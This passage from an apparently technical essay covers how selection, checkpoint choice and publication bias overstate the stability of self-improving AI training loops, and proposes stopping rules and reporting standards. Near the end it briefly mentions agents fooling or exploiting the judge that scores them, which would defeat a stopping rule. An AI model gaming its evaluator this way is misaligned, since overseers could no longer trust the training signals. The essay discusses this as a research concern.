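If four trials scored 20, 30, 40 and 50, the expected score is 35 for one trial drawn at random and 41.25 for the better of two drawn with replacement. If a stable run scores 1 and a collapsed run scores 0, the expected best score from $n$ runs is $1-(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the fraction of runs that are stable.

The value for a single trial is the most useful one for judging unattended training. It is the average of all the trials, which is the expected result for a system that picks a setting at random and keeps it. The number of trials can also change which method looks better. In one example in *Show Your Work*, a simple classifier did better than a neural network when there were fewer than ten trials and worse when there were more.

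*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimator is biased and found that it tends to be too low. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Using each pair of different trials once gives 43.3 instead of 41.25 in the example. The single-trial value does not have this bias.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) discusses a common safeguard, which is to train the winner again on new seeds and report only those runs. The Eureka team did this for its final rewards. The new runs don't show how well a system would do if it had to find the setting itself, which Patterson and colleagues treat as a separate problem. They argue that a system in real use can rarely try many settings, so it needs either fixed settings or an automatic way to choose them, and reinforcement learning has no general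 method for that yet.

### The best of several checkpoints

Random measurement error can inflate the best score from five R-Zero rounds, and the average overestimate grows with the number of checkpoints compared. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score exceeds the true level by about $1.54\sigma$ on average. With a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, the overestimate is about 2.3 points.

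Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, and a team usually tests them on the same questions, so their errors tend to move together. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the excess becomes

$$1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

It drops to 1.6 points at $\rho$ = 0.5 and to 0.7 points at $\rho$ = 0.9.

On a small test, however, 1.5 points may be far too low for $\sigma$. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. At $\sigma$ = 5, choosing the best of ten independent measurements would add 7.7 points. Averaging many attempts per question, as the Self-Rewarded Training team did, greatly reduces the problem.

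A team that repeats only the evaluation can miss most of the noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training one recipe with three seeds while keeping the data, settings and benchmark the same. Variation between the training runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation that papers usually report.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, give the same runs three scores, which shows how much the reporting rule matters. In their benchmark, AI agents choose training data for a small model over five rounds, aiming to improve it in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. There is no judge; the agents see scores from tests with known answers, and the team keeps a second set of tests hidden. When Claude Code with Opus-5 chose the data for Qwen3-4B-Base, the hidden scores averaged over the five subjects changed as follows:

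| Version reported | Change from the starting model (points) |
|---|---|
| Last round | −0.7 |
| Round with the best average on the visible tests | +1.7 |
| Best round for each subject on the hidden tests | +2.8 |

The last row combines scores from different rounds, so according to the paper, no single model achieved it. The middle row fairly represents the score someone would get by using the visible tests to choose a version. Only the first row shows the model's score after all five rounds of training, which was slightly lower than its starting score.

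### Publication

Suppose 30% of projects end with a stable loop, and teams publish 80% of those but only 10% of the failures. Out of 100 projects, readers see 24 stable ones and 7 failures, so 77% of the published projects are stable.

The calculation is easier to reverse with odds, the number of stable projects divided by the number of failures:

$$\text{published odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{share of stable projects published}}{\text{share of failed projects published}}$$

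Here the odds that a loop is stable rise from 30:70 among all loops to 24:7 among published ones, a factor of eight. This means 77% of published loops are stable, and dividing their odds by eight gives the true figure of 30%. If teams published stable projects only twice as often as unstable ones, the same 77% would imply a true figure of 63%. The correct factor can't be determined from the published share alone.

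In another field, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, found a way to estimate the distortion from published results. They studied programs that diagnose brain disorders. Small studies in that literature often report higher accuracy than large ones, although more data should help. In their model, a study with $n$ participants gets accuracy

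$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n$$

and the team publishes it only if $y_n$ is above some threshold. $A$ is the accuracy that the method would approach with unlimited data. The middle term is a shortfall that shrinks as $n$ grows, and $w_n$ is noise, plus a boost from overfitting, which also shrinks with $n$. A threshold therefore distorts small studies most, and the pattern across study sizes reveals how strong the distortion is.

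In simulations, the method recovered the true curve from the published results without knowing the threshold. It worked less consistently on real studies. For diagnosing schizophrenia from brain scans, it estimated a limit of 73% (interval 70% to 81%), and a study of 1,100 people had reported 80%. For autism, it estimated 87% (interval 80% to 93%), but a later study of 1,026 people reached only 75%.

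Self-improvement research doesn't yet have the data for a correction like this. The correction requires many published runs of similar loops at a range of sizes, with noise that shrinks in a known way as size increases, but the existing papers use different models, judges, run lengths and definitions of success.

### Why the effects don't multiply

The overall overestimate can't be calculated by treating each effect as a factor and multiplying. In the examples, tuning raised the stable share from 20% to 89%, a factor of about 4.5, and publication raised it from 30% to 77%, a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying 20% by both factors gives about 230%, but a share can't exceed 100%.

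The product is wrong because a failed run that could be removed from the record in several ways can be removed only once. If a team has already replaced an unstable setting with a stable one, it has no failure to leave unpublished, so selective publication has a smaller effect. Starting from a stable share of 89%, the same publication rates raise it to 99%, a gain of only 10 points.

The other effects don't fit into the product because they aren't shares of projects. The best-checkpoint effect is measured in points on a test, and the 63% limit for short runs describes what one result can rule out.

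Shared causes matter as much as overlap. Ten settings for the same model on the same problems may all fail for one reason, such as a weak judge. The table keeps the share of stable settings at 20% and changes only how closely the ten settings resemble each other:

| How the ten settings behave | Projects that find a stable setting | Published projects that are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89% | 99% |
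| Like three independent settings | 49% | 88% |
| All alike | 20% | 67% |

In every row, a system that picks one setting at random has a 20% chance of staying stable. With these invented rates, the published record would overstate that system's chances by 47 to 79 percentage points. Random picking is a pessimistic assumption, because an unattended system could start from a published setting instead. How much that helps depends on whether the setting still works when the model and the questions change, as they do in a loop that keeps improving.

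### When published results understate stability

Some of the missing failures came from bugs. Once a team fixes a bug, it won't break later runs, so counting the failures it caused would make the repaired loop look worse than it is. But those failures still matter for a system that writes or changes its own training code.

As with R-Zero, a method may also look worse as someone else's baseline than when its inventors run it. Patterson and colleagues call part of this the designer's curse. In one of their examples, a standard algorithm performed poorly on the Lunar Lander game with settings made for another task, but improved greatly after retuning. Unequal tuning may also explain part of the contrast between the new method in *Co-rewarding* and its collapsed baselines.

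Stronger models may last longer. In the comparison of seven models by He and colleagues, most of the models that collapsed later were newer. When Rahman and colleagues trained several small models for a long time on self-generated rewards, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, stayed stable, and only with majority voting on mathematics problems. The same model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty, and He and colleagues had seen it collapse at step 160 even with majority voting. The result therefore depends on the combination of model, reward, problems and settings, and a run with last year's small model is weak evidence about whether a much stronger one would collapse. But a stronger agent might also find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

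An unattended system could also have a stopping rule that works. With Wang and colleagues' rule, which tracks new information, reporting the best checkpoint would have overstated the average of their six loops by less than a point. In a separate test of the team's own method, adding only the stopping rule raised the average from 50.18 to 52.49.

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) offers a stopping rule with a more formal basis. After each round, a program compares the new version with the previous one on a set of paired outcomes and bets that the improvement is no longer worthwhile. Disappointing outcomes increase its stake, and good ones reduce it. Once the combined evidence passes a threshold, the program stops the loop and returns the version that preceded the estimated end of useful improvement.

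The program starts a fresh bet in every round because good outcomes early on would otherwise shrink the stake. In an invented example, each disappointing outcome multiplies the stake by 1.2, each good one multiplies it by 0.8, and the threshold for stopping is 20 times the starting stake. After ten good outcomes, the original bet would need 29 disappointing ones in a row to reach the threshold, while a fresh bet would need 17. Tolerating fewer false alarms requires a higher threshold, which delays the stop. The test also depends on accurate outcomes. If they come from a judge that the agent has fooled, the stake will keep shrinking while the agent gets worse.

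Early stopping can also hide a recovery, like that of the self-verifying agent on Countdown, or further gains, like Olmo 3's.

### What a report would need

To estimate unattended stability, a reader first needs a run length that the team fixed before training. The team should report this length in steps and questions as well as rounds, because a round lasted 15 solver steps in R-Zero and 300 in DICE. Patterson and colleagues recommend a fixed number of steps for a similar reason. If every agent gets the same number of attempts, one might take 9,999 steps in its first attempt while another takes 100, and the agent with more steps would seem to have learned faster. The planned length should also go well past the expected peak, so that the run can show any later decline.

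The report should give the score at that planned end next to the best score, along with the rule and the questions used to select the best score. *ParetoRSI-Gym* does this for all nine pairings of a research agent and a starting model, so readers can see that the last round had the best visible score in only two of them.

Readers also need the results from every seed, including those that did badly. Patterson and colleagues mention that animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that do badly at a maze, partly because genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks have been identified. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge about their failed runs, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution about dropping any.

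Three seeds are better than one, but a recipe that collapses in 30% of runs will still show no collapse in three seeds 34% of the time. Comparing average scores can take many more seeds. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published handbook on this kind of training, calculates how many seeds each method needs when scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Few teams can run that many seeds with a large model, so most should report a wide uncertainty.

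The number of settings that the team tried belongs in the report too. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against their own checklist. Of these papers, 74% gave at least some of their best settings, 10% gave the number of trials, and 8% gave the range of values searched. Readers of many of the papers could therefore copy those settings but not learn how many others had been tried. None of the papers covered every item on the checklist.

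Finally, a reader also needs a log of what people did during and between the runs. An entry might record that a second judge's score had fallen twice in a row by step 240, that a researcher stopped the run and lowered the learning rate, and that the next run started from step 200. It should also record whether the warning came from labelled answers, a person reading outputs, or a signal that a program could compute. A reader can then tell which stops an unattended system could have made. If a copy of the stopped run kept training, the log should include how it ended.
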